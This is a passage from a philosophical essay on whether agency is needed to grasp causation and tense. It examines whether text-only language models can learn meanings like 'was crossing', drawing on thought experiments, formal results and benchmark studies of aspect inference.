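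In a reply to Woodward, Price grants that the 1993 theory lacked some things Woodward rightly stresses, but he maintains that the subjective element survives. His best argument concerns the direction of causation. Parents who raise a child in Berlin can expect doughnut cravings later. An experimenter who induces the craving in an adult makes a Berlin childhood no more likely, because the experimenter's action has replaced the childhood as the source of the craving. In both cases the action comes just *before* the thing it changes, so it breaks only the links to earlier events. Price thinks this placement simply reflects how people are oriented in time, and that an account of interventions without agents can't explain it.

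### The intelligent tree

One way to find out what agency contributes is to imagine a thinker that lacks it. In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) imagined "a kind of intelligent tree" that watches and thinks but can't intervene. He accepted a good part of the agency view, holding that if one event causes another, it must make sense to bring about the first so that the second happens, and that people could arrive at causal beliefs only by starting with things they did on purpose. Even so, he was inclined to think that the tree would have some concept of cause, though a different one from ours, and that it would notice the direction of causation.

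To show this, he described a world like ours in which everything happens in reverse. A sapling shrinks to a pip. An apple forms around the pip out of bits of soil, rolls along the ground, picks up speed, bounces a few times and leaps on to a branch. Trees watching this could not satisfactorily explain the rolling by what led up to it. If they could follow every molecule in the soil, they could in principle predict it, but it would remain an astonishing coincidence that the molecules always push the apple towards an apple tree. They would do better to explain each event by what comes after it. In the actual world they would do better with what comes before, and they could find that out just by watching.

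*The impossibility of backwards causation* objects that explaining events by later ones in a world without agents doesn't require causes that come after their effects. Price also takes the tree's concept to be one of explanation. If so, the tree could understand that the valley flooded because the dam burst, but it would have no use for "in order to". This weakens premise 2, because the perfect and "when" mostly need the kind of connection the tree could grasp.

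Dummett's trees communicate, which is a problem for the example because telling a neighbor about an apple is an action. Anyone who uses a language acts, so all speakers are agents, and there is no language of pure observers to compare with ours. In that sense, premise 2 can't be tested directly.

Price's angels are a purer case. In his version of the film, they have no wishes about the material world and make no decisions in it. Each sits on one Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do, though the angel's presence unsettles the person in unpredictable ways. Price then asks the reader to imagine a mind that relates to its own body as the angel relates to the Berliner. It would know a great deal about itself without deciding anything. "Control simply isn't one of its words", he writes. This seems to show that a mind can know about itself, and even affect the world,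 without being an agent, but not that such a mind would be unable to tell the past from the future.

### Low entropy and footprints

A physical account of that difference begins with entropy, which measures roughly how many microscopic arrangements look the same on the large scale. Lukewarm water has far more such arrangements than warm water with an ice cube in it, so the ice melts and doesn't form again. But the basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so they can't explain by themselves why entropy was lower yesterday. Albert (2001), in *Time and chance*, therefore adds the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy.

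A footprint on a beach shows what the Past Hypothesis adds. If nothing disturbs the sand, it will most probably crumble into a smoother surface. The laws of physics work the same way in both directions of time, so the same reasoning about the past implies that the footprint most probably formed by chance from smoother sand. The Past Hypothesis rules out most histories of that kind, which makes a foot the much more likely explanation. There is no matching assumption about the end of the universe, which is why the sand can record past walkers but not future ones.

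Albert treats influence in a similar way. According to Loew's *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2017), Albert holds the Past Hypothesis fixed when asking what would have happened if things had been different. Loewer's *Counterfactuals and the second law* gives the example "if I were to strike this match there would be an explosion". Striking the match could make a very large difference to the room a minute later, but the history leading up to it would hardly need to differ, because it has to connect the same beginning with almost the same present.

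*Present Records of the Past Hypothesis* disputes this explanation of records, arguing that Albert and Loewer can't justify their probabilities without relying on the records they want to explain. It starts instead from what philosophers call the fork asymmetry. When separate things match, they usually have a common source in the past and seldom a common result in the future. For example, two newspapers carry the same headline because of something that happened yesterday. But an observer that can't act could notice this pattern too.

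Ismael combines the physics with the standpoint of an agent. *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* (2023) accepts the interventionist account of causation and finds that an objective asymmetry, rooted in the growth of entropy, underlies the causal one. *The Open Universe* asks why the past seems fixed and the future open. Price discusses her example of a woman who expects to leave footprints if she walks across a beach and chooses her route accordingly. He points out that an angel could predict the footprints just as well, and that only choosing the route requires an agent. He also imagines agents who act on a virtual world where entropy runs the opposite way from their own, and argues that the direction of control and the direction of entropy would no longer match there.

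That is a good reason to keep the two directions distinct, but it doesn't help much with actual languages, because both directions point the same way for all their speakers. Price himself says that people's orientation in time no doubt reflects the growth of entropy on which their existence depends. Price and Weslake (2008), in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, still prefer to start from human deliberation, because they want to explain why causes matter to people making decisions. *The Asymmetry of Influence* suggests a way to combine the two approaches. People can influence the past in some respectable senses, but such influence is of no practical use, and ordinary thinking counts only influence on the future as genuine. Physics would then explain how the two kinds of influence differ, and agency would explain why people care about influence on the future.

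Albert, Loewer and Woodward were not mainly writing about creatures that only watch, but all these accounts have consequences for one.

| Account | What a pure watcher could have | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey and Price | evidence about past and future | control, and the ordinary difference between cause and effect |
| Dummett | explanations that run one way in time | the idea of doing one thing in order that another should happen |
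| Albert and Loewer | records of the past only, and the same facts about what would have happened | nothing that concerns the direction of time |
| Woodward | causes, learned from natural experiments | experiments of its own |

On three of the four accounts, someone who only observes can gain at least a limited understanding of "because". *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from the way people talk, arguing that agency can't account for all the conditions under which they describe things causally.

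### "Now" and "over"

Tense has a more direct connection with action. In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it starts at noon. He sits in his office until noon, then gets up and goes. He believed all along that the meeting starts at noon, so that belief can't explain why he gets up then rather than ten minutes earlier. He gets up because he has come to believe that it starts *now*. Perry called this the problem of the essential indexical. An indexical is a word such as "now" or "I", whose reference depends on when it is used and by whom. Here "now" is essential because the explanation no longer works if a date or time replaces it.

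Tenses serve the same purpose. A diary lists a meeting at noon, whatever the current time is. "The meeting has started" and "the meeting will start" can both describe that entry, but an attendee needs to hurry after hearing the first and still has time after hearing the second. Agents therefore have a good reason to use words that locate events relative to the present.

Twenty years before Perry, the logician Arthur Prior made a similar point about relief. When something unpleasant ends, people say "Thank goodness that's over." They don't mean "Thank goodness it ends on Friday, 15 June 1954," even if that is the date, because they could have known the date weeks before and felt no relief.

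Prior's case requires someone who cares what happens, but not someone who can act. A tree that suffered in dry weather could be glad that a drought was over, even though it could do nothing to end it. Even an observer with no feelings would have some use for "now". If it expects an eclipse at noon and sees none, it can't conclude that it was wrong unless it knows that noon has come.

Agency also cannot explain which languages have tense, since speakers of tenseless languages such as Mandarin and Kalaallisut need to act at particular times too. Perry's argument gives agents a reason to be able to say "now", but it doesn't determine whether their verbs mark time.

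### Where a word comes from and who can learn it

Concepts can depend on facts about their users in different ways, as Ismael points out in her discussion of Price. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, but fingers aren't part of what "forty" means, and a child born without hands can learn to use the word. Human purposes are part of what "weed" means, because a weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. Even so, people who have never gardened can learn the word, just as people who have never sailed can learn "capsize".

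Premise 1 could therefore be true of a word even if premise 2 is false of it. Price's angels, who predict what Berliners will do, would eventually see a man jump for a shelf he can't reach. To predict that he will probably fetch a chair, they would need the idea that English speakers express with "try". That idea involves a goal, but the angels would have got it without trying to do anything themselves. People may also have developed some of their words for goals to predict one another. If so, those words have agentive meaning but come from watching agents, and whether another observer could learn them depends on what it can find out about goals.

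One version of premise 2 would settle who can learn. Dummett believed that people could reach causal beliefs only through their own deliberate actions, and if that holds for every possible learner, a creature that has never acted can't reach them. He states this belief without arguing for it, and he goes on to allow the tree a concept of cause anyway. Menzies and Price don't provide the missing argument. They hold that experience of acting teaches people what it is to bring something about, but they don't have to show that it is the only way to learn this, because they can escape the charge of circularity with just one way that doesn't already rely on the idea of a cause.

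## Whether text contains enough information to recover what speakers mean

Price's angels can watch a man jump for a shelf and then fetch a chair, but a text-only model has only what people happened to write down. It would have to learn from that what "try" means, and that "was crossing" leaves open whether the person got across. According to premise 3's claim about information, text doesn't contain enough information for this, however clever the reader is.

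### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), give the best-known argument that language models can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions that speakers use them to convey. These intentions concern something outside language, such as a window, a bank account or an imaginary world. They think models can't learn standing meaning from text alone either. Standing meaning is the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same from one use to the next. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, traces it to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

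In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

The octopus does well while A writes about her day, because small talk only has to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can't build anything. But B has often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to messages about ropes and nails, so the octopus sends that. A is pleased, but only because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon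 from some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to send, and A would realize she wasn't talking to B if she survived long enough.

Bender and Koller typed a similar plea for help with a bear into a demonstration of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but they have also been trained on images and through practice on tasks, so their success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

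The bear scene depends on what the octopus has overheard. A and B have spent their evenings exchanging "trivial notes about their daily lives", and presumably neither of them ever explained how to fight off an animal. Bender and Koller later answer the objection that there is a great deal of text in the world by saying that the amount is irrelevant, since the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. But more small talk would not give the octopus the variety of text that a language model is trained on, which includes hunting stories, advice from park rangers and arguments about whether to play dead. The story establishes only that nobody can learn about bears from people who never mention them. The octopus also doesn't need to know which objects are sticks in order to save A, because she can see the sticks and it only has to send her the right words.

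Bender and Koller also reply that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. This follows only if the octopus can do nothing but memorize. A child who has learned to add can work out sums she has never seen. The dispute is over whether text would allow a learner to do something similar with new messages, and the octopus thought experiment can't settle that.

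Bender and Koller's example from programming is easier to test. Suppose developers train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does when it runs, and then ask it to execute a program. Bender and Koller consider this hopeless. But such code contains unit tests, in which programmers write down the result that a piece of code should give. They concede that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

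### What assertions give away

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the point about unit tests mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. A programmer who writes "x = 3; assert x == 3" expects the assertion to hold, so the assertion is evidence about what "=" does. Similarly, the English sentence "The man in the hat is my uncle" indicates that two descriptions fit one man.

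The learner in their proofs gets far more help than a reader. It can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and the answer is always correct. This is enough in a language where every expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner lists all possible strings, shortest first. Given "2+2", it checks each string in turn until it reaches one with the same value, "4", and records that string's position in the list. "1+3" leads to the same position and "2+3" to a different one, so the learner can tell whether any two expressions are equal by comparing their positions. Harnad's worry about dictionaries remains, because the learner has a perfect dictionary of equivalents but has never encountered four of anything.

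The method can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of short programs that each check whether a number n is less than a secret number. The number n varies from program to program, but the secret number stays the same and may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks about 5, 80 and 1,000, and all three are less than the secret number. That number could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. After any finite series of such answers, the learner still can't tell whether the secret number is finite, so it can't get every program right.

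This result is only limited evidence that tense can't be learned from text, even though "The meeting has started" is true at some times and false at others. It requires numbers with no upper limit and a learner who may never make a mistake. If n stays below a million, about twenty well-chosen questions are enough to find the secret number. Merrill and colleagues suspect that natural language is, if anything, harder than code, but they don't claim to have proved anything about it. The result also gives no reason to prefer acting to reading. Someone who could run the programs would learn only whether n is less than the secret number for the values they tried, which the learner already finds out by asking. Real readers are worse off than this learner because they can't choose what other people assert.

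In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial languages. The models learned to reproduce relations of meaning when each expression had a fixed value. They did less well when values depended on context, though learning was still possible. The paper also reports poor performance on a form of context dependence in English, where swapping two names for the same person can change whether a sentence is true. For example, "Lois thinks Superman can fly" may be true while "Lois thinks Clark Kent can fly" is false.

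### Reading entailments off probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. Much of the difference between "crossed" and "was crossing" lies in what they entail, so it matters whether entailments can be recovered from text. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that they can under certain assumptions.

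Their simplest proof is about speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. If x and y are sentences and p(x y) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y, then

x entails y if and only if p(x y) = p(x x).

After saying x, the speaker is exactly as likely to say y as to repeat x. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "She crossed" and "She was crossing". Half of its speakers saw a woman reach the other side, so both sentences are true for them. The other half saw a lorry hit her halfway, so only "She was crossing" is true for them. If every speaker produces two sentences, the probabilities are as follows.

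| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| She crossed | She crossed | 1/8 |
| She crossed | She was crossing | 1/8 |
| She was crossing | She was crossing | 5/8 |
| She was crossing | She crossed | 1/8 |

The two continuations are equally likely after "She crossed", so "She crossed" entails "She was crossing". They are not equally likely after "She was crossing", so that sentence doesn't entail "She crossed". Someone who had only these four probabilities could work out that a person can be crossing and never get across, without knowing what a road is.

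Nobody talks like this, so the main proof uses speakers who follow the principles of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described. They try to be informative and brief. They wouldn't say "I have two cats. I have a cat," because the second sentence adds nothing. For these speakers,

x entails y if and only if p(x y) / p(x end) = p(y y) / p(y end),

where "end" means that the text stops there. In other words, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

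The proof requires a model whose probabilities are exactly right and speakers who gain nothing by telling a listener something twice. Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences would also take a huge amount of text. Merrill and colleagues calculate that four-word sentences need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3. Longer sentences are much rarer, so ten-word sentences need about 10¹⁷. A model that generalizes needs less text, as even a very simple one did in their simulations. But the formula includes the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row, and because this hardly ever happens, training does little to make a model's estimate of it accurate.

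Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the largest version of Llama 2. The test distinguished entailed sentences from others well above chance on all the broad collections of sentence pairs, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. Entailed sentences were *more* likely to come next than the theory predicted. To find out why, the researchers searched books, news, reviews and encyclopedia articles for sentences that followed from the five sentences before them. These made up between about 0.2% and 2% of the total, compared with at most about one in 100,000 for Grice's speakers, because real people explain themselves and repeat things.

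So the proof relies on a wrong assumption about how people write, but text does contain some evidence of entailment. Models that were better at predicting text also did better on the reversed test, as one would expect if prediction requires some knowledge of entailment. But none of these experiments tested tense or aspect separately.

### A limit on guessing what someone meant

Entailments depend on standing meaning, but a speaker may mean much more on a particular occasion, as the witness who wanted to blame the driver did. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls standing meaning "linguistic meaning" and intended meaning "speaker meaning". In August 2026, Cheng and Cotterell published a result in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* about how often anyone could recover the intended meaning from an utterance alone.

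Their model of communication has three main parts: the speaker's intended meaning M, the context C and the utterance U. The context influences what the speaker wants to convey, and the speaker chooses words to suit both. The listener shares the context and infers the meaning from it and the words.

They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who knows only the utterance. It has two components:

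H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty about the meaning M that remains when a listener knows both the utterance U and the context C. Cheng and Cotterell assume that this is small, because people generally understand one another. I(M;C|U) is how much the context adds to what the utterance reveals about the meaning. For example, a police officer at the scene knows who "she" is in "She was crossing the road", but someone who finds the sentence on a slip of paper doesn't.

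Suppose there are K possible meanings and P is the probability of guessing the right one. Using a standard theorem of information theory, Fano's inequality, Cheng and Cotterell show that

P ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(P)) / log₂(K − 1)

Here H₂(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Since P is on both sides, we have to find the limit by trying values of P until the two sides are equal.

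Suppose the slip of paper could mean five different things, and 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain after reading it. Then log₂(K − 1) = log₂ 4 = 2. With P = 0.69, H₂(P) is about 0.89 and the right-hand side is about 0.70, so the inequality holds. With P = 0.70, the right-hand side is about 0.69, so the inequality fails. Therefore, no method of reading the slip can be right more than about 69% of the time.

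With 1.5 bits of uncertainty among five meanings, the best guess is right at most 69% of the time, and only if one meaning has that probability and the other four are equally likely. If one meaning has a probability of 50%, two have 25% each and two are impossible, the uncertainty is still 1.5 bits, but the best guess is right only half the time.

The limit applies to every reader of the slip, whether a model trained on everything ever written or a person who crosses roads every day.

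### Symbols, dropped pronouns and colors

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the limit on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each had one fixed meaning. The other five worked like a cipher with the context as its key, so a reader could learn nothing about their meaning without the context but could work it out exactly with it. The researchers made six languages that used the two kinds of symbol in different proportions, and trained small neural networks to guess meanings from symbols alone. The networks did better on languages that used fixed-meaning symbols more often, and never exceeded the limit.

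The next experiment used Mandarin, whose speakers can drop a pronoun that listeners can work out, as in "Have chewing gum?" for "Do you have chewing gum?" The data were 904,996 television subtitles, each with one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped 20.3% of the time. Cheng and Cotterell tested six models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had also learned from images. They trained a small network to predict the correct pronoun from each model's internal activity as it processed the subtitle.

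The calculated limit was about 93%. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one, and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. None of the models did much better than this rule.

Cheng and Cotterell calculated the 93% figure by counting only thirteen forms, the twelve pronouns and a gap. They ignored the rest of the sentence, which is often informative. In English, the "am" in "Am sorry" shows that the missing word is "I". Mandarin sentences can give clues too, though not through verb endings. The limit for someone who reads the whole subtitle must therefore be at least 93%, and may be well above it. Cheng and Cotterell also point out that larger models than theirs might get closer to the limit.

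The models trained on images had no clear advantage, which is the result most relevant to the argument about agents. Their training included many pictures, but nobody showed them the scene in which the character asked for chewing gum.

The last experiment used a game in which two people see the same three color chips. The speaker knows which chip is the target and types a message, such as "Darkish red", and the listener clicks on a chip. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They then used the models' activations to predict the target color from the message alone, as a point in a cube with sides of length 1. They estimated that at most 70% of predictions could fall within 0.2 of the target, and all six models stayed below this. The human listeners had an easier task, since they only had to choose among three chips, but context helps listeners by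 narrowing down what a word like "purple", which covers a whole region of colors, could refer to.

### Context in words

The theorem is about decoding a single utterance without its context, although the paper's title describes a limit on learning a language from texts. A person can know what "she" means without knowing who "she" is on the slip of paper, and this wouldn't show that they had failed to learn English. The same is true of "was crossing". The theorem therefore doesn't limit what a model can learn about the standing meaning of tense or aspect.

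Texts also contain much of the context. Cheng and Cotterell define C as everything apart from the current utterance, including the earlier conversation. Write T for the text that comes before the utterance and E for everything else, such as the room and the speaker's face. A standard rule for splitting information then gives

I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;E|U,T)

A text-only model can use whatever T reveals, so the last term is the only part it can't recover. The experiments didn't measure that term, which probably varies a great deal from text to text. A novelist has to put everything readers need on the page, so readers usually know whether the heroine reached the other side of the road, whereas a scriptwriter can leave that for the camera to show. If the slip of paper came at the end of a three-page witness statement, most of the 1.5 bits might disappear.

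Interaction helps when it provides the missing context. A robot at the scene can look at the road, and a chatbot can ask who was crossing, though the answer will usually be text. But years of practice in streets or on websites won't let a model identify who "she" is on this slip, just as training on images didn't show who had the chewing gum.

### Texts as the work of agents

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the main argument for learning meaning from text. It starts from the observation that people write for reasons, and that those reasons affect what they write next. On Andreas's account, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces an utterance. The training text contains only the utterances. But someone who writes that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs, so a model trained only to predict text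 will predict it better if it represents what kind of person wrote it. Andreas claims that models sometimes form rough, partial representations of writers' beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text they generate.

Andreas illustrates this with a made-up encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, others believe a different set, and a third group believes both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without indicating which type of author had written each article. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could tell the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the statements it generated were ones that such authors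 believe.

The writers in this encyclopedia don't want anything, so it shows only that a network can pick up very simple beliefs. A 2017 experiment with real product reviews, which Andreas describes, comes closer to showing that a network can pick up intentions. Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favorable, and it predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. By setting the unit's value by hand, the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints.

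He also discusses an experiment on what Moens and Steedman called consequent states. Li and colleagues (2021) gave models text adventures and descriptions of simple laboratory work. The researchers could infer facts about the objects, such as whether a beaker was empty, from the models' internal activity with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied them. When they edited this activity to represent a beaker as empty, the models never generated an instruction to pour it out. So these models had learned part of what follows from emptying something.

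There is less evidence about desires. Lin and colleagues (2022) asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard introduction, about 38% of the answers were true. An introduction that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who thinks carefully raised this to only 58%, and one that contained conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. None of the introductions contained the facts needed to answer the questions, so the models must have connected a type of writer with what such a writer would say.

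Andreas says these results cover only narrow parts of what an agent's mind contains, and he doubts that training on text alone will produce robust planning or long-term memory. He thinks text training could provide a starting point that makes later training on interaction much faster.

Texts also record what happened, including what people did and how it turned out. Recipes, court transcripts and accounts of expeditions are full of plans, failures and changes of mind. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, accept the comparison of texts to records but stress how much such records leave out. The same words fit many different situations, so more text may never settle which one was real. For example, "She was crossing the road" fits any width of road and any walking speed. But neither detail is part of what "was crossing" means, so a learner of English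 doesn't need them to learn the phrase.

Alaswad and colleagues also invented a game called FLUX and wrote its rules in ordinary language. They turned the rules into a simulator, and programs that learned inside it by reinforcement learning won about 79% of their games, while language models that played from the text won about 11%. The researchers take this as support for world models. But the result also favors the view that text contains enough information, since the simulator came from the written rules. The language models had everything they needed to play well but lacked the ability to use it.

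### Meaning that leaves no trace

In an appendix to their 2022 paper on entailment, Merrill and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't assume speakers follow Grice. The exact probabilities of all texts determine which sentences entail which if and only if any two hypotheses about what the sentences mean that imply different entailments also imply different probabilities for some text. The proof doesn't provide a method for finding the entailments, and there may be none that a computer could carry out. But it shows that a defender of premise 3 would need an agentive meaning that makes no difference to what anybody writes.

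The goal in "was crossing" does leave traces in text. Of the two women who stepped off the kerb, one wanted to reach the far side and the other wanted to pick up a hat. If "was crossing" requires the aim of getting across, people can write of the second woman, "She wasn't crossing, she'd only gone to get her hat", but the sentence makes little sense if the phrase requires only walking in that direction. Lawyers, insurers and novelists all have reason to write such sentences. "Try" leaves even clearer traces, because people often write that somebody tried a door and found it locked, and hardly ever that ice tried to melt.

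The feeling of effort is a better candidate. Perhaps two people could differ in how trying feels and yet say the same things in all circumstances, so no text would reveal the difference. But they would also agree about every use of "try", and neither would ever have grounds to correct the other. It is therefore hard to see why the difference should belong to the meaning of the word rather than to the claim about experience.

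Text leaves out some of what speakers mean. When a climbing instructor says "Shift your weight like this", the pupil can see the movement and copy it, but a transcript records only the words. Writers can describe the movement, but they may never describe small differences in force or balance that matter to the climber. This meaning is agentive in the strict sense because it concerns control of the body, but it is very different from the meaning of tense and aspect.

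A trace can also exist in principle but be missing from the texts people have actually written. Some facts about action are so obvious that hardly anyone mentions them, and some languages have few texts. Andreas warns that models' inferences about writers probably get worse or disappear in such languages. A model that had to learn one of them from a single shelf of books might not be able to tell which verb ending means "finished".

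## What text-trained models get right and wrong about time

Describing time and keeping track of the current time are different abilities, and a language model could have the first without the second. Similarly, a patient who wakes up after a long operation knows what "yesterday" means but may not know what day it is.

Text seems to contain enough information for a learner to work out that "was crossing" doesn't imply the crossing was completed. Models may not have worked this out, though, and their mistakes about time can have several causes. A model may lack part of the meaning, as we would expect if the argument about agents is right. It may have learned the meaning but be misled by the fact that people in stories usually finish what they start building. Or it may have no clock. Only mistakes caused by missing meaning support premise 3.

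### Did the carpenter build the gazebo?

The most direct test of aspect is Ma and Miyao's *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026). They chose 100 verbs for actions with an endpoint, such as "build" and "cross", and 100 for actions without one, such as "run". For each verb they wrote two sentences, one where the action is interrupted and one where the outcome is left open, for a total of 400 items. The model receives a sentence with a verb form like "was building" and labels the plain past version ("built") true, false or unknown. Its instructions are to behave like a strict logician and make no common-sense assumptions.

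The table gives the range of scores for seven models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| What the model reads | Question | Correct answer | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame | Did he build a gazebo? | false | 3–47% |
| The athletes were running on the track, but it started to hail | Did they run? | true | 85–98% |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo | Did he build a gazebo? | unknown | 0–47% |
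| The athletes were running on the track | Did they run? | true | 97–100% |

When the outcome was open, six of the seven models inferred in 94 to 100% of cases that the action was completed, and the seventh, Qwen2.5, did so in 53%. The high scores on running mean little, because a model that turns every "was -ing" into a plain past would get those items right anyway. All seven models had further training to follow instructions, so they aren't strictly text-only, but such training mostly teaches a model what kind of answer people want.

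Mentioning an interruption helped less than it should have. Llama 3.1 answered "true" in 51% of the interrupted cases, down from 98% when the outcome was open, and Qwen2.5 didn't improve at all. The test also counts "unknown" as wrong here, but that error is more defensible, because the carpenter might have started again after the storm, and one can't rule that out by strict logic alone. DeepSeek's model was right in only 4% of these cases, but it answered "true" in 47%, so it presumably chose "unknown" in most of the rest.

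Ma and Miyao then tried to cure the problem with better instructions. These are Llama's scores when nothing interrupts the action:

| Instruction | "Was building" | "Was running" |
|---|---|---|
| Be a strict logician | 2% | 98% |
| The same, with the rule about endpoints spelled out | 36% | 99% |
| Analyze the timing of the event before answering | 67% | 65% |
| First list three ways the result might not happen | 97% | 0% |

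The instruction is partly responsible for the collapse in the last row. It asks for three situations in which the action occurs but the stated result doesn't. A carpenter can run out of money before finishing a gazebo, but nobody can be running without having run, so for the athletes the instruction asks for something impossible and pushes the model toward the wrong answer. The request to analyze the timing first is fairer, but it also made some answers worse. Gemma 2, for example, replaced one blanket rule with another, rising from 6% to 98% on "was building" and falling from 100% to 15% on "was running".

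Stating the rule in the prompt did not hurt Llama's performance, but it raised Mistral's score on "was building" only from 2% to 6% and left DeepSeek's at zero. Mistral and DeepSeek had the rule and failed to apply it, so they did not grasp it. The question is whether they would have needed to act to learn it.

Ma and Miyao's results for five sizes of Qwen2.5, with the original strict instruction, suggest that they wouldn't.

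| Parameters | "Was building", outcome open | "Was building", interrupted | "Was running", not interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| 7 billion | 47% | 20% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 39% | 24% | 98% |
| 32 billion | 91% | 53% | 92% |
| 72 billion | 84% | 43% | 97% |

The 32-billion-parameter model mostly gets both "was building" and "was running" right, which it couldn't do by applying one rule to both. The five models differ mainly in size, and the larger ones had no more experience of acting than the smaller ones. If understanding this difference required acting, making the model larger shouldn't have helped so much. But performance doesn't improve steadily with size, and even the 72-billion-parameter model is still weak on the interrupted cases.

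### What people infer

The "correct" answers in this test come from linguistic theory. Three native speakers checked that the sentences were clear and natural, but Ma and Miyao didn't ask them whether the carpenter had built the gazebo.

Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024), in *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, asked 108 native English speakers whether, if "I was building a house" is true, "I built a house" must also be true. Participants answered on a slider from "No" to "Yes". The analysis covered 30 phrases describing events with an endpoint, and according to theory the answer should be "No" for all of them. People leaned clearly toward "No" for just four: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching the summit and returning home. They leaned clearly toward "Yes" for 14, including eating a strawberry, and were divided over the other 12. One participant reported considering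 how likely the person was to finish.

So a model that answered as people do would fail many of Ma and Miyao's items. This only partly explains the small models' errors. People judge completion differently for a strawberry than for a novel, while six of the seven models inferred completion almost every time. Unlike the people, the models also had explicit instructions to set common sense aside.

A follow-up, *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity* (Pruś, Steedman and Lopez, 2025), added interruptions, such as a bird stealing the strawberry. Answers moved significantly toward "No" for only about half of the phrases that describe extended actions with an endpoint, such as "eat a strawberry" and "build a house". People remained divided over whether someone had "read a book" even when told that the reader never finished the last chapter. Their disagreement is reasonable, because "I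 read a book" can also mean "I did some reading".

Pruś and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They asked each question 100 times at each of three randomness settings. The table gives the share of "Yes" answers for some of the phrases.

| Phrase | No interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| build a house | 0% | 0% |
| eat a strawberry | 94% | 0% |
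| drink a shot of vodka | 94% | 0% |
| walk up a mountain | 4% | 3% |
| read a book | 0% | 85% |
| study history | 25% | 100% |

GPT-4's answers seem to reflect sensible expectations about which actions people finish, and they change when the sentence contradicts those expectations. Its answers on reading a book and studying history are odd. Anyone who was studying history has studied history, even if they were interrupted. Perhaps GPT-4 interpreted "studied history" as completing a degree.

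Pruś and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers differ from people's because it has no experience of the real world. Their comparison can't show this, because it compares the spread of one model's repeated answers with the spread of answers among about fifty people. A single person who heard the same question a hundred times would presumably give much the same answer each time, so a model could understand the phrases as well as any one participant and still fail to reproduce the group's disagreements. Learning that people usually finish their strawberries also doesn't seem to require experience of eating them.

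Ma and Miyao attribute the errors to the way stories are told. Writers tend to mention a goal when it matters to the outcome, and the outcome is often success. The small models did worst with verbs for making things. In the interrupted cases, they averaged 18% on those verbs and 46% on verbs of movement such as "cross", although there were only eight of the latter. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has counted how often texts that contain "was building" go on to report a finished building. A learner also has to learn two patterns. Most crossings succeed, but interruptions should be more common after "was crossing" than after "crossed". The small models' answers fit the first pattern, and the larger Qwen models seem to have learned the second as well.

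### The order of events

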